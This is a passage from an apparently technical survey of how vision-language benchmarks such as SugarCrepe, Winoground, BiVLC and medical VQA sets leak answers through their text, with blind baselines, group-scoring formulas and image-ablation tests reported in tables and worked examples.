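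The choice of score also matters when a model is given the image. Delisle and Perona found that leaving out the division raised the SugarCrepe score of BLIP-2, a successor of BLIP, by about 11 points.

Averages over tasks can hide these leaks. LLaMA-13B's normalised score averages 52.5% on SugarCrepe, which is close to chance, but its scores on the seven tasks range from 16.3% to 71.5%. The audit's summary measure for whole benchmarks, the mean of L_unnorm(true) − L_unnorm(false) over all items, has the same weakness, because leaks in opposite directions cancel out. Even so, it was far from zero for several of the 12 benchmarks on which it was computed, with ARO, CREPE, VL-CheckList, VALSE and SugarCrepe among the worst.

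Udandarao and colleagues also trained captioning models on web data and fine-tuned some of them on MS-COCO. At test time, these models received only the two captions and chose the one with the higher normalised likelihood. The table compares one of the fine-tuned captioners with the text-only LLaMA-13B and with CLIP, which also received the images.

| SugarCrepe task | CLIP | LLaMA-13B, normalised | LLaMA-13B, unnormalised | Blind captioner |
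|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added attribute | 68.2 | 51.6 | 93.6 | 99.3 |
| Added object | 77.2 | 16.3 | 92.0 | 97.8 |
| Replaced attribute | 80.0 | 55.3 | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| Replaced relation | 69.2 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 81.6 |
| Replaced object | 90.9 | 43.2 | 46.3 | 71.6 |
| Swapped attributes | 64.0 | 71.5 | 69.5 | 78.4 |
| Swapped objects | 61.4 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 74.4 |
| Average | 72.9 | 52.5 | 70.9 | 82.4 |

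The blind captioner outscores CLIP by 9.5 points on average and is nearly perfect on added words. CLIP is clearly ahead only when an object or an attribute was replaced. Fine-tuning on MS-COCO accounts for little of the captioner's average, since the same captioner averaged 79.0% without it. Fine-tuning matters most for replaced objects, where it raised the score from 58.5% to 71.6%, presumably because the model learned which objects MS-COCO captions tend to mention.

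On VL-CheckList, the best blind captioner averaged 79.2% and CLIP averaged 71.6%. CLIP was ahead on objects, as it had been in 2023, but on relations it scored 64.1% while the captioners scored up to 88.1%. The results on VALSE were much closer, and only one of six blind baselines, LLaMA-13B with the normalised score, beat CLIP, by 65.4% to 64.0%. VALSE does leak badly in places (on swapped actions, LLaMA-13B scored up to 88.6% and CLIP 68.6%), but the audit gives little reason to dismiss the whole benchmark.

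### Why the filter missed so much

SugarCrepe had gone through adversarial refinement, so the blind captioner's success needs explaining. The grammar model used in the filter is a version of DistilBERT, a small language model, trained on sentences labelled as acceptable or not. Udandarao and colleagues reran it on SugarCrepe, along with three models not used in the filtering.

| Text-only model | Added object | Replaced relation | Average of seven tasks |
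|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, grammar (the filter) | 46.2 | 53.1 | 52.7 |
| DistilBERT, paraphrases (MRPC data) | 88.5 | 63.6 | 67.8 |
| DistilBERT, paraphrases (QQP data) | 96.6 | 63.1 | 68.5 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 97.2 | 74.0 | 79.5 |

The two paraphrase models have the same architecture as the filter and differ from it only in their later training, which had nothing to do with judging plausibility. They still scored about 68%. Refinement had balanced the items on two ratings but left all other differences between true and false captions unchanged.

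Flan-T5-XL's 97.2% on added objects in the audit seems to come from totalling token scores without averaging them. Lin and colleagues averaged over tokens when they scored SugarCrepe with the same model, and got 51.4% on replacements, 57.6% on swaps and 40.9% on additions. BLIP, given noise instead of an image, scored 75.9%, 77.1% and 70.9% on the same three kinds of item, even with averaging. The correct caption can therefore be picked without the image more often than the averaged scores from general language models suggest. BLIP was trained on image captions, so it can estimate how typical a caption is better than a general language model can.

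Filtering on length as well would not work for foils made by adding words. The foil is always the longer caption in these items, so the mirror cells, which would hold items with a longer true caption, are empty, and the algorithm would delete all 2,754 items. The designer has to fix this earlier, when writing the captions. For example, if the foil gets "and a trash can", the true caption could get "and a parked car", provided there is one in the picture.

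Adding more detectors to the grid also loses more items. Going from two detectors to three increases the number of cells from 10,000 to a million. With a few thousand items, most occupied cells would have an empty mirror cell, so the filter would discard their items.

Gandhi and colleagues used a gentler procedure to balance their 2026 benchmark on three text-only models. They repeatedly removed the roughly 1% of questions that contributed most to the bias and stopped when all three models were close to chance. Even so, only 27 to 45% of the questions about whole captions remained, depending on the type of caption. The chance-level scores they report come from the same three models, and a fourth might do better, as happened with SugarCrepe.

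Their data from before the balancing show how much bias one language model can detect after filtering with others. They had already discarded every foil whose log-likelihood, averaged over two small language models, differed from the true caption's by more than 5, or 8 for relations. GPT-2 Large still assigned the true caption a higher likelihood in up to 75% of the remaining pairs. The threshold also allowed large differences, since a difference of 5 in log-likelihood makes one caption about 150 times as probable as the other.

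Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking true and false captions from the same source. That should help, but Gandhi and colleagues had a language model word their true captions too, and the false ones still stood out. Replacing a word in a finished sentence probably leaves a trace, whether a person or a model wrote it.

Another recommendation is to offer more than two captions. This lowers the chance level, but a model can still identify the true caption from the text alone. CREPE's items have six options, and Vera picked the true caption over the swapped ones 70.8% of the time. The audit's remaining proposal is to score several images and captions together, which at least gives no credit to a model that always prefers the same caption.

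### Recent models against the blind baselines

Comparing 82.4% with 72.9% exaggerates the blind captioner's advantage, because the lower score comes from a small 2021 CLIP model with no extra training on MS-COCO. Hsieh and colleagues had already tested a CLIP model with 2.5 billion parameters, and its seven SugarCrepe scores average 81.9%. The blind captioner leads that model by only 0.5 points, but a model that is given the images should be well ahead.

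CLIP models fine-tuned on MS-COCO offer a fairer comparison, since the captioner was also trained on that dataset. Kwon and colleagues compared six such models, which scored between 77.9% and 87.0% on SugarCrepe. The best is less than five points above the blind captioner. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) warns that training on MS-COCO may leak knowledge into SugarCrepe, whose images and captions come from the same dataset.

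In 2026, SugarCrepe scores depend on the type of model. The 22 dual encoders that Delisle and Perona tested, including the recent SigLIP 2 family, scored between 78.4% and 84.9%. Generative models, which take in the image and the caption together, scored much higher in tests by Gandhi and colleagues. Qwen3-VL-8B reached 94.7%, InternVL3.5-8B 93.9% and Gemma3-12B 91.3%.

Such figures are only roughly comparable across papers. The same small CLIP model scores 72.9% in the audit, 73.2% in Kwon and colleagues' paper, 78.6% in Delisle and Perona's and 81.0% in Gandhi and colleagues'. Averaging over items instead of tasks explains part of the spread, and would raise the audit's scores to 76.5% for CLIP and 84.2% for the blind captioner. With that averaging, the dual encoders do no better than a model without images, while the generative models still score about ten points higher than it does.

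It is less certain how much of a generative model's score reflects the image. If the captioner answers some items reliably and the rest at random, a score of 82.4% means it answers about 65% of the items reliably.

Suppose Qwen3-VL-8B could answer the same items correctly from the text alone. To reach 94.7% overall, it would have to get about 85% of the remaining items right, where guessing gives 50%. If it ignored the text cues, its accuracy from the image would be the full 94.7%. Either way, it must be using the image. For a dual encoder that scores 84.4% overall, the same calculation puts its accuracy from the image between 56%, hardly better than guessing, and 84.4%. SugarCrepe therefore still separates good generative models from ones that see only the text, but it cannot show whether a dual encoder has the ability it was built to test.

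The problem is worse on CREPE, where the best of Kwon and colleagues' fine-tuned models averaged 42.5%, while BLIP without images had scored at least 55.4% on each of the three tasks. On VALSE, by contrast, their best model reached 76.2%, about 11 points above the audit's best blind baseline.

Lin and colleagues offer a way to correct a generative model's answers for the caption's own probability. Instead of ranking captions t by P(t | image), they rank them by

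P(t | image) / P(t)^α,

where P(t) is the probability that the model gives the caption when it sees only noise. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = 1 the correction is complete. On ARO's two word-order tasks, the full correction took BLIP from 99.4% and 99.5% down to 32.4% and 44.5%, so almost all of its apparent skill had come from the wording. On SugarCrepe, BLIP fell only from 93.3% to 83.2% on replacements, from 91.0% to 85.5% on swaps and from 91.0% to 85.9% on additions. The full correction tends to favour rare captions too strongly, so these figures may understate what BLIP gets from the image.

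## Pairing images with captions and scoring them as a group

The correction by Lin and colleagues removes a caption's own probability from the result after the test. A designer can do much the same in advance by using two images and two captions, each true of exactly one image, so that each caption is the right answer once and the wrong answer once. A plausible caption then has no overall advantage, because its plausibility helps on one image and hurts equally on the other.

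*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known benchmark of this kind. Four experts wrote 400 pairs of captions and chose photographs for them from the Getty Images library. Both captions in a pair contain the same words in a different order, as in "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". Without this rule, one caption might mention a dog and the other a cat, and a model could match them to the photographs by recognising the animals. To match the mug and grass captions, it has to work out which thing is inside the other.

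### Three scores and their chance levels

The score s(C, I) is the number a model gives to the match between caption C and image I. CLIP produces this score directly, but generative models do not, which makes them awkward to test on Winoground, as *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) points out. A common workaround is to ask the model whether the image shows what the caption describes and use the probability of "yes" as the score.

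Caption C₀ belongs to image I₀ and C₁ to I₁, so each item gives four numbers. Suppose a model produces these:

| | Photo I₀ (mug in grass) | Photo I₁ (grass in mug) |
|---|---|---|
| C₀, "there is a mug in some grass" | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| C₁, "there is some grass in a mug" | 0.28 | 0.25 |

To earn the text score, the model must pick the right caption for both images:

s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₁, I₀) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₀, I₁).

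It does, since 0.30 > 0.28 and 0.25 > 0.24. To earn the image score, it must pick the right image for both captions:

s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₀, I₁) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₁, I₀).

The model fails here because it scores the second caption 0.28 with the wrong photo and only 0.25 with the right one. The group score requires all four inequalities to hold, so the model gets no credit for this item.

A model that assigns four independent random numbers satisfies any one inequality half the time. The two inequalities for the text score involve different numbers, so both hold with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the same goes for the image score. The group score requires both correct matches to score higher than both wrong ones. Four numbers can fall in 4! = 24 orders, and the correct matches take the top two places in 2! × 2! = 4 of them, so the chance level is 4/24 = 1/6. Multiplying the chance levels for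 the text and image scores would give 1/16, which is wrong because their inequalities share numbers.

This figure applies only to models that output numerical scores. If a model instead answers four separate either-or questions, random guessing gets all four right in 1/16 of the groups.

### What happens to a model that ignores one input

A model that ignores the image rates each caption the same for both images. It cannot rank C₀ above C₁ for one image and below it for the other, so its text score is zero. Its image score is also zero, because its ratings for the two images tie. A model that uses only the images also gets zero on both scores. Either model would get 50% on separate two-choice questions.

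*EViL-Probe* (Bexte, Horbach and Zesch, 2024) compiles existing data into 46 datasets with a single format and measures how well BERT, a text-only language model, can pick the true caption. BERT was right 82% of the time on VALSE's swapped actions, but 50% of the time on Winoground, where each caption is true of one image and false of another.

Group scoring can also change the ranking of models that do use the images. *BiVLC* (Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues, 2024) extends SugarCrepe by generating an image for each false caption. Open CapPa, a captioning model, scored 90.6% on SugarCrepe, well ahead of the four CLIP models tested. Its group score on BiVLC was 42.0%, the lowest of the seven models, compared with 49.1% for the original CLIP. Miranda and colleagues attribute the drop to the language bias of its text decoder, which helps on SugarCrepe but hurts on BiVLC, where each caption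 is the wrong answer for one of the two images.

On Winoground, crowd workers reached a group score of 85.5%, while none of the models tested in 2022 reached the chance level of 16.7%. The best model, VinVL, scored 14.5%, and CLIP scored 8.0%. With 400 items, random guessing can easily score about 4 points above or below chance, so VinVL's result is indistinguishable from guessing. CLIP's score is too far below chance for random guessing to explain.

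A likely reason is that the models favour one of the two images whatever the caption. Every model had a lower image score than text score, and most had a group score of zero on pairs of photographs from the same series, which showed the same people in similar lighting. Thrush and colleagues suggest that the vision encoders could not tell such similar pictures apart well enough, so the models defaulted to preferring one image or caption.

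### Generated images next to photographs

Finding a real photograph of grass in a mug takes effort, so many designers generate the second image. For BiVLC, Miranda and colleagues used an image generator to make four pictures for each false caption. Annotators chose the best picture or rejected all four, and a second round removed items in which the generated picture also fitted the original caption. The two rounds discarded 61% of the items and left 2,933 groups. Each group contains a photograph with a human-written caption and a generated image with a machine-written caption.

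Udandarao and colleagues warn that generated images are easy to distinguish from real ones. In a test with one true caption and two images, a model could get everything right by always choosing the photograph. A group score prevents this because each image is the right answer once. But a model could still succeed by recognising the machine-made image and the machine-written caption and matching them. Miranda and colleagues gave all captions the same capitalisation and final punctuation to hide their origin, and report that telling synthetic from natural material was not enough to do well. However, a model that could tell them apart without error would get every group right, so their finding holds only for detectors about as good as theirs.

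The difference between the images can also lower a score. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) found that SigLIP 2, a recent relative of CLIP, tends to give BiVLC's generated images higher scores than its photographs. The model's accuracy at choosing the right image was over 68 points higher for machine-written captions than for human-written ones. Generated images tend to show clearly whatever the caption mentions, whereas the objects in a photograph may be small or partly hidden.

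This complicates one of Miranda and colleagues' main conclusions from BiVLC, that models are weak at choosing images. People were about equally good at choosing captions (90.4%) and images (93.0%), while CLIP scored 75.8% and 52.4%. Some of the models' weakness may come from a preference for generated pictures, which has little to do with understanding how the parts of a scene fit together.

The remedy is to take both images from the same kind of source. Winoground uses only photographs, while ColorSwap, whose captions swap colour words, uses only generated images. Video frames are another option, but their quality can be poor. Many of EqBen's images come from videos, and Miranda and colleagues note that some were so dark or blurry that the benchmark's makers released a cleaner subset of 280 pairs.

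### Items that are hard for other reasons

Balanced items can still test the wrong thing. In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) went through all 400 items and tagged those that involved something other than composition (the way word order determines meaning).

| Tag | Items | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not compositional | 30 | The swapped words belong to a compound or idiom, such as "banana split", or change their meaning |
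| Ambiguous | 46 | Taken alone, a caption fits both images or does not quite fit either |
| Visually difficult | 38 | The deciding detail is small, blurred or in the background |
| Unusual image | 56 | At least one image is unrealistic or very unusual |
| Unusual text | 50 | The wording is awkward, as in "the water rests below the sail" for a picture of a boat |
| Complex reasoning | 78 | The answer requires outside knowledge, such as which animals are cold-blooded |
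| No tag | 171 | |

Some items have several tags, so the counts add up to more than 400. Only the 171 untagged items, fewer than half, test composition without any of these complications.

The ambiguous items are a problem because people and models judged one caption with one image at a time. All ten crowd workers accepted "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both of its photographs, one of a child looking through the glass and one of a child merely holding it. Someone who saw both photographs could work out that the caption is meant for the second. But someone who saw only the first had no reason to reject the caption, since the child there has a magnifying glass too.

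Non-compositional items tend to raise scores. Thrush and colleagues give the example of "presenting the watch" and "watching the present", where the shared word parts form different words. CLIP had a text score of 80.8% on the 26 items in the same category as this example, slightly above the human score of 76.9%. Its text score on the whole benchmark was 30.8%. On the 38 visually difficult items, CLIP's group score was zero, while random guessing would get about six right. Diwan and colleagues suggest that some of these images may not give the model enough detail.

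These flaws do not fully explain the low scores of the 2022 models, which also did badly on the 171 untagged items. In another experiment, Diwan and colleagues found that the models failed in different ways. They had each model search all 800 captions for the one that belonged to a given image. The two captions of a pair use the same words, so a model that recognises the scene but ignores word order should still rank the right caption first or second. CLIP did so for 47.9% of the images and LXMERT, an older model, for 6.9%. LXMERT therefore usually failed to find the right scene, so its low group score is weak evidence about how it handles word order. Designers can run the same search on any paired benchmark before attributing a low score to poor compositional understanding.

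### Adding a second true caption

Many benchmarks have only one image per item because adding a second is expensive. A model can do well on these benchmarks by giving any edited caption a lower score, whether or not the edit made it false. Designers can detect this by adding an edited caption that is still true.

Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024), in *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset*, did this for the SugarCrepe items with replaced or swapped words. A language model rewrote each true caption in different words, a second copy of the model checked that the meaning was the same, and two experts corrected the results. With P₁ and P₂ for the true captions and N for the false one, a model gets credit only if

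s(P₁, I) > s(N, I) and s(P₂, I) > s(N, I).

For a guesser, each of the three captions is equally likely to get the lowest score, so the chance level is 1/3.

On SugarCrepe's swapped-object items, the model ALBEF scored higher than CLIP (63.2% against 59.2%). With the second true caption added, ALBEF's score fell to 28.9% and CLIP's to 45.2%. ALBEF often ranked a false caption in familiar words above a true one in new words, so its lead on SugarCrepe is not evidence that it understood the captions better.

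This design allows another shortcut if the model sees all three captions at once. Two of them agree and the third contradicts them, so the third must be false. Dumpala and colleagues gave people only the captions, and those people identified the false one in 93 to 98% of cases. Evaluators therefore have to show the model one caption at a time, each with the image.

Bexte and colleagues separately test edits that keep a caption true and edits that make it false. If a picture shows two dogs, changing the caption to "two animals" gives a positive probe, and changing it to "two cats" gives a negative one. The model judges each caption independently and accepts it if the predicted probability of a match is above 0.5. It gets credit only if it judges both the original and the edited caption correctly, so random answers score 25%. A model that accepts every caption scores 100% on positive probes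 and 0% on negative ones, so neither score is informative without the other.

ALBEF and BLIP both scored 29% on the negative probes, but on the positive probes ALBEF scored 41% and BLIP 65%. Bexte and colleagues take this as a sign that positive probes can separate models that otherwise look equal. But BLIP's advantage on true captions could come from a lower threshold for accepting any caption. On the negative probes, where half the captions are true and half false, both models got 63% of the single judgements right, so each accepted true captions more often than false ones by the same 26 points.

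Lee (2025), in *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*, measures the reaction to wording directly. Lee took 40,000 MS-COCO images with their human captions and made paraphrases, many of them simple additions such as "a photo of". The invariance error is the average size of the change in score,

mean of |s(c, I) − s(c′, I)|,

where c is the original caption and c′ a paraphrase. Lee also replaced an object, colour or number to make the caption false and counted how often the original scored higher, which a guesser would achieve half the time. A small CLIP model had an invariance error of 0.008 and ranked the original first in 86.6% of cases. A SigLIP model of similar size had an error of 0.055 and ranked the original first in only 47.4%.

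One model may spread its scores over a wider range than another, so it is more informative to compare each model's error with its own average gap between true and false captions. The gap for CLIP was 0.024, three times the error. The gap for SigLIP was −0.017, meaning that false captions scored higher on average. This is surprisingly bad for crude replacements such as one animal for another. Even the newer SigLIP 2 got only 64.9%, although every SigLIP 2 model that Delisle and Perona tested scored at least 78% on SugarCrepe, where the false captions are subtler. A mistake in preparing the text for these models could also produce such numbers, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

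### Does strict scoring hide an ability?

Group scoring was supposed to make benchmarks harder to cheat. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that it has made models look worse than they are. They propose GroupMatch, which gives credit if the right way of pairing up the whole group has a higher total than the wrong way:

s(C₀, I₀) + s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₀, I₁) + s(C₁, I₀).

In the mug example, the right pairing adds up to 0.55 and the wrong one to 0.52, so the model now gets credit. If the scores are random, either total is equally likely to be larger, so the chance level is 1/2. For three images and three captions, the chance level is 1/6 under GroupMatch and 1/60 under the group score.

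The table shows results in per cent for two small models and GPT-4.1. MMVP-VLM, another benchmark with two images and two captions per group, tests visual details that models tend to miss.

| Benchmark | Model | Group score (chance 16.7) | GroupMatch (chance 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | CLIP-B16 | 7.3 | 60.0 |
| | SigLIP-B16 | 10.3 | 67.0 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 69.8 | 91.4 |
| MMVP-VLM | CLIP-B16 | 5.2 | 72.6 |
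| | SigLIP-B16 | 23.0 | 81.5 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 68.2 | 88.5 |
| ColorSwap | CLIP-B16 | 12.0 | 77.7 |
| | SigLIP-B16 | 30.3 | 88.0 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 91.1 | 97.4 |

Simple algebra shows how such large gains can arise. Suppose a model adds a bonus d to the score of every correct match, but also scores some captions and some images higher than others regardless of what they are paired with. It earns the text score only if the gap between the two captions is smaller than d, and the image score only if the gap between the two images is smaller than d. Under GroupMatch, each caption and each image appears once on each side of the inequality, so these gaps cancel and any positive bonus is enough. In the mug example, the bonus is 0.015, but the model scores the first photograph 0.045 higher than the second regardless of the caption, so it fails the image score even though it has some information about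 what is inside what.

This supports Zhu and colleagues, and it fits the below-chance scores on Winoground, since a strong preference for one image would produce them. But much of the gain comes from the easier test. Switching from the group score to GroupMatch also raises a model with random scores from 16.7% to 50%, or 33 points, while SigLIP-B16 gained 57 points on Winoground. After the usual correction for guessing, SigLIP-B16's 67.0% corresponds to 34% of items solved, and CLIP's 60.0% to 20%. GPT-4.1's corrected score rises from 64% under the group score to 83% under GroupMatch.

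Zhu and colleagues also describe how to turn a GroupMatch result into an ordinary group score. The model picks the pairing with the higher total, then trains on that choice until all four inequalities hold for that pairing. On this basis, they present GPT-4.1's 91.4% as the first Winoground result above the human 85.5%. The comparison is unfair to the humans, who judged each caption and image separately and could not use the fact that each caption belongs to exactly one image. Thrush and colleagues expected people to score substantially higher if they saw both images and both captions together.

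Withholding the groups tests whether GroupMatch reveals an ability or supplies help. Zhu and colleagues put all the images and captions of a benchmark into one pool and looked for the one-to-one assignment with the highest total score. SigLIP-B16 dropped from 67.0% to 44.4% on Winoground and from 81.5% to 39.6% on MMVP-VLM, but stayed at 88.0% on ColorSwap. A model that always found the right pair of captions and then guessed which caption went with which image would get about 50%. A large part of the GroupMatch result on Winoground and MMVP-VLM therefore depended on knowing which two images and two captions belonged together, while this knowledge made no difference on ColorSwap.

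The full method also trains the model repeatedly on the pairings it is most confident about, using the test items but not their correct answers. This raised SigLIP-B16 to 72.5% on Winoground. It also improved results on SugarCrepe, where each item has only one image and GroupMatch is the same as ordinary scoring. Because these results come from models trained on the test items, they should be reported separately from results obtained without that training.

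Which score to use depends on the claim. A search engine that ranks photographs for a single query has no second caption to cancel its bias toward certain images, so the stricter scores better reflect how it would perform. GroupMatch is better for the narrower claim that a model's scores contain some information about word order, as long as readers compare it with 50%.

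## Testing a benchmark with the image removed or masked

Group scoring gives no credit to a model that doesn't use one of its inputs, but it requires linked sets of images and captions, which most benchmarks lack. On an ordinary benchmark, an evaluator can remove an input and measure how much of the score remains. If a model answers 60% of the questions correctly with the images and 45% without them, the vision-blind gap is 15 points.

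### What each condition isolates

Suppose an item has a photograph of a laid table, the question "What is to the left of the plate?" and four options: a fork (the right answer), a candle, a vase and a lobster. A model that sees only the question and options can choose the fork because people usually put it there. If the photograph shows no candle, vase or lobster, a model that sees only the photograph and options can also choose correctly.

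| Condition | What the model gets | What a score above chance suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No image | Question and options | The wording or general knowledge gives the answer |
| No question | Image and options | Only one option fits the picture |
| Options only | Options | True options differ from false ones in style or plausibility |
| Wrong image | Question, options and another item's image | The same as with no image, but the input has its usual format |
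| Masked region | Everything except the part of the image that the question is about | The text or the rest of the image gives the answer |
| Single frame | One frame of a video | The question does not need motion or a sequence of events |
| Shuffled frames | All frames in random order | The order of events does not matter |
| Silence | A video without its sound | The sound is not needed |

Most of these conditions include the options, so the designer needs to measure their effect before interpreting the other scores. If a model scores 40% from the options alone and 42% with the question added, the question contributes almost nothing, and the designer should rewrite the options.

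To remove the image, Liao and colleagues replaced it with a grey blank, Lin and colleagues with random noise, and Madaan and colleagues with another item's picture. A blank or noise may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so a low score can result from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. A wrong picture looks normal but may contain evidence for a wrong option. If it does, a model that uses images will do worse than with no image, and that drop is evidence that the model uses them.

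### Four conditions for every item

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, an October 2026 paper, use such conditions to diagnose single items. They gave 14 models each item with both the image and the question, with only one of them, and with neither. The options were always there. Let p₍ᵥₜ₎, p₍ᵥ₎, p₍ₜ₎ and p₍₀₎ be a typical model's chances of answering correctly with both, with the image only, with the question only and with neither. The item then gets four scores:

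- redundant (either input is enough): min(p₍ᵥ₎, p₍ₜ₎) − p₍₀₎
- visual: p₍ᵥ₎ − max(p₍ₜ₎, p₍₀₎)
- textual: p₍ₜ₎ − max(p₍ᵥ₎, p₍₀₎)
- synergistic (both inputs are needed): p₍ᵥₜ₎ − max(p₍ᵥ₎, p₍ₜ₎)

An item's label is the category with the highest score. Suppose models get an item right 25% of the time with neither input, 30% with only the image, 80% with only the question and 85% with both. Its four scores are 0.05, −0.50, 0.50 and 0.05. The textual score, 0.50, is the highest, so the item is labelled textual.

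The method estimates these chances with a statistical model instead of using raw accuracies. It accounts for each tested model's ability and each item's difficulty, and also uses a separate estimate of how much information the image and the text provide about the answer.

To check the labels, Zhang and colleagues had people answer 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks (ScienceQA, MMMU and SEED-Bench). They kept only items that most people could answer when given both the question and the image. Five people then answered each item without the image, and five without the question. An input counted as sufficient if at least three of the five people given it answered correctly. The method's labels agreed with the human ones for 61% of items on average, compared with 42% for labels from raw accuracy differences and 25% for random labels. This agreement is too low to justify deleting any particular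 item based on its label, though the labels may still describe a benchmark as a whole.

Some of the disagreement may come from the human labels. If five people guess, a majority will be correct on 10% of items with four options and on half of items with two. One of the paper's examples of a textual item has only two options, asking whether a black rockfish or a sea otter contains matter that was once part of phytoplankton.

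A model that answers correctly without seeing the question doesn't always use a shortcut. Another example asks for the capital of Wyoming and shows a map with Wyoming highlighted. Someone who sees only the map and the four state capitals given as options can guess the question, but still has to recognise Wyoming to answer it.

In *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on *PoVisLE*, a set of 2,366 questions about Polish language and culture. While writing it, they revised questions that models could answer without the image, and multiple-choice items that models could answer without the question. On the finished multiple-choice items, six model configurations, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, scored 45 to 66% with both the question and the image, 40 to 56% without the question, and 4 to 29% without the image. The models therefore kept most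 of their score without the question, even after the revisions.

Scores without the image are hard to interpret. Kołos and colleagues ask each multiple-choice question several times, moving the options round one place each time, and give credit only if the model is right every time. The paper puts the chance of earning credit by guessing afresh each time at 0.4%. But a model that picks the same answer in every order, even for no good reason, will be right on about a quarter of four-option items. A blind score of 24 or 29% may therefore reflect consistency without any useful cue.

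### Leaving the image out without saying so

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran blind tests on four leading models of late 2025 (GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5), all of which now have successors. Three of the six benchmarks they used are medical: VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert-level medicine). The others are MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, and two video benchmarks, Video-MMMU and Video-MME.

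The researchers left out the images but kept the prompts, which still told the model to answer from the image. Models seldom objected. In a separate test with 200 questions about nonexistent pictures, models described the missing picture without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompts included instructions like those evaluators often add, most models did so 90 to 100% of the time. Asadi and colleagues call these invented descriptions mirages.

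Their main measure, the mirage score, is accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them. It averaged 70 to 80% per model and ranged from 60 to 99% across benchmarks. Lucky guesses inflate this ratio. On VQA-RAD, which consists of yes/no questions, a model that scores 75% with the images would get a mirage score of 67% by guessing at random without them. Subtracting the chance level from both accuracies before dividing gives a fairer figure. For GPT-5.1 on MedXpertQA-MM, this lowers the ratio from 67% to 52%.

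The paper gives detailed counts for three models on three benchmarks. The table shows these counts as percentages, and its last column gives scores with images on the questions that remained after filtering.

| Benchmark (chance) | Model | Without images | With images | With images, after filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (25) | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 67.1 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 68.2 |
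| | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (20) | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 41.1 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 39.1 |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 52.3 |
| MicroVQA (20) | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 22.1 |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 23.2 |

In these counts, images added 37 points to Gemini-3-Pro's blind score of 32 on MicroVQA, and 40 points to its blind score of 38 on MedXpertQA-MM. This contradicts the statement by Asadi and colleagues that every model, on every benchmark, scored more points without images than the images added. Gemini-3-Pro had the lowest blind score and the highest score with images on all three benchmarks, so a strong model need not rely heavily on the text.

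Telling a model that the image is missing can lower its accuracy. Asadi and colleagues added a sentence to GPT-5.1's prompt saying that the image had been removed and asking for its best guess with a reason. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it was lower in 23 of 30 subjects, higher in five and the same in two. They suggest that a model responding as if an image were present uses hidden patterns in the questions that it does not use when told to guess. Alternatively, the added sentence may have led GPT-5.1 to reason less or with more caution. They made this comparison with only one model. Evaluators who announce the missing image, as Zhang and colleagues did, may therefore underestimate how much can be answered from the text alone. It is safer to run both versions and report the higher score.

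Some of the blind accuracy may come from memory. The prompts named the benchmark, and adding the name alone raised Gemini-3-Pro's blind scores on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. If a model saw the questions in training, writing new ones will help much more than rewording the answer options.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every large multimodal model in the comparison and exceeded the radiologists' average by more than 10%. This is weak evidence about how the large models answer, because the small one was trained on ReXVQA's own training questions. But it shows that the questions, like FOIL's captions, contain patterns a model can learn without the images, so outscoring radiologists on this benchmark does not prove that a model can read X-rays.

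### What the B-Clean filter removes

The last column of the table comes from B-Clean, a filter that Asadi and colleagues propose for comparing models fairly. Each model first answers the benchmark without images. The evaluator then deletes every question that any model got right and scores the models, with images, on the remaining questions. With three models, the filter deleted 75% of MMMU-Pro, 74% of MedXpertQA-MM and 77% of MicroVQA.

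Many of these deletions would happen on a perfect benchmark. Three models that guess independently among four options will between them get

1 − (3/4)³ = 58%

of the questions right, and B-Clean deletes them all. With five options the figure is 49%.

Checking whether models succeed on the same questions without the image can help distinguish leaked answers from lucky guesses. If the wording gives away certain answers, the models' blind successes should overlap, leaving more questions that every model misses. On MicroVQA, the three models' blind error rates multiply to 0.56 × 0.55 × 0.68 = 21%, the share of questions that all three would miss if their successes were unrelated. The actual share was 23%. The overlap was larger on MedXpertQA-MM (26%, against an expected 18%) and MMMU-Pro (25%, against 15%).

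On MicroVQA, the models scored well above chance without images, but their correct answers hardly clustered on particular questions. Perhaps the wording of most questions rules out an option or two. If so, the benchmark has no separate group of flawed questions to delete, and the questions left after filtering may give away as much about the answer as those removed.

The surviving questions are also an unusual sample, because every model answered them incorrectly without the image. A model that ignored the image and repeated its blind answers would therefore score zero, well below chance, and relying partly on the text would also lower a model's score. GPT-5.1's score of 15.4% on MicroVQA may be an example. It answered 37 of 240 questions correctly, while guessing would average 48, though luck alone would produce a score this low about one time in twenty. The two Gemini models scored just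 above chance.

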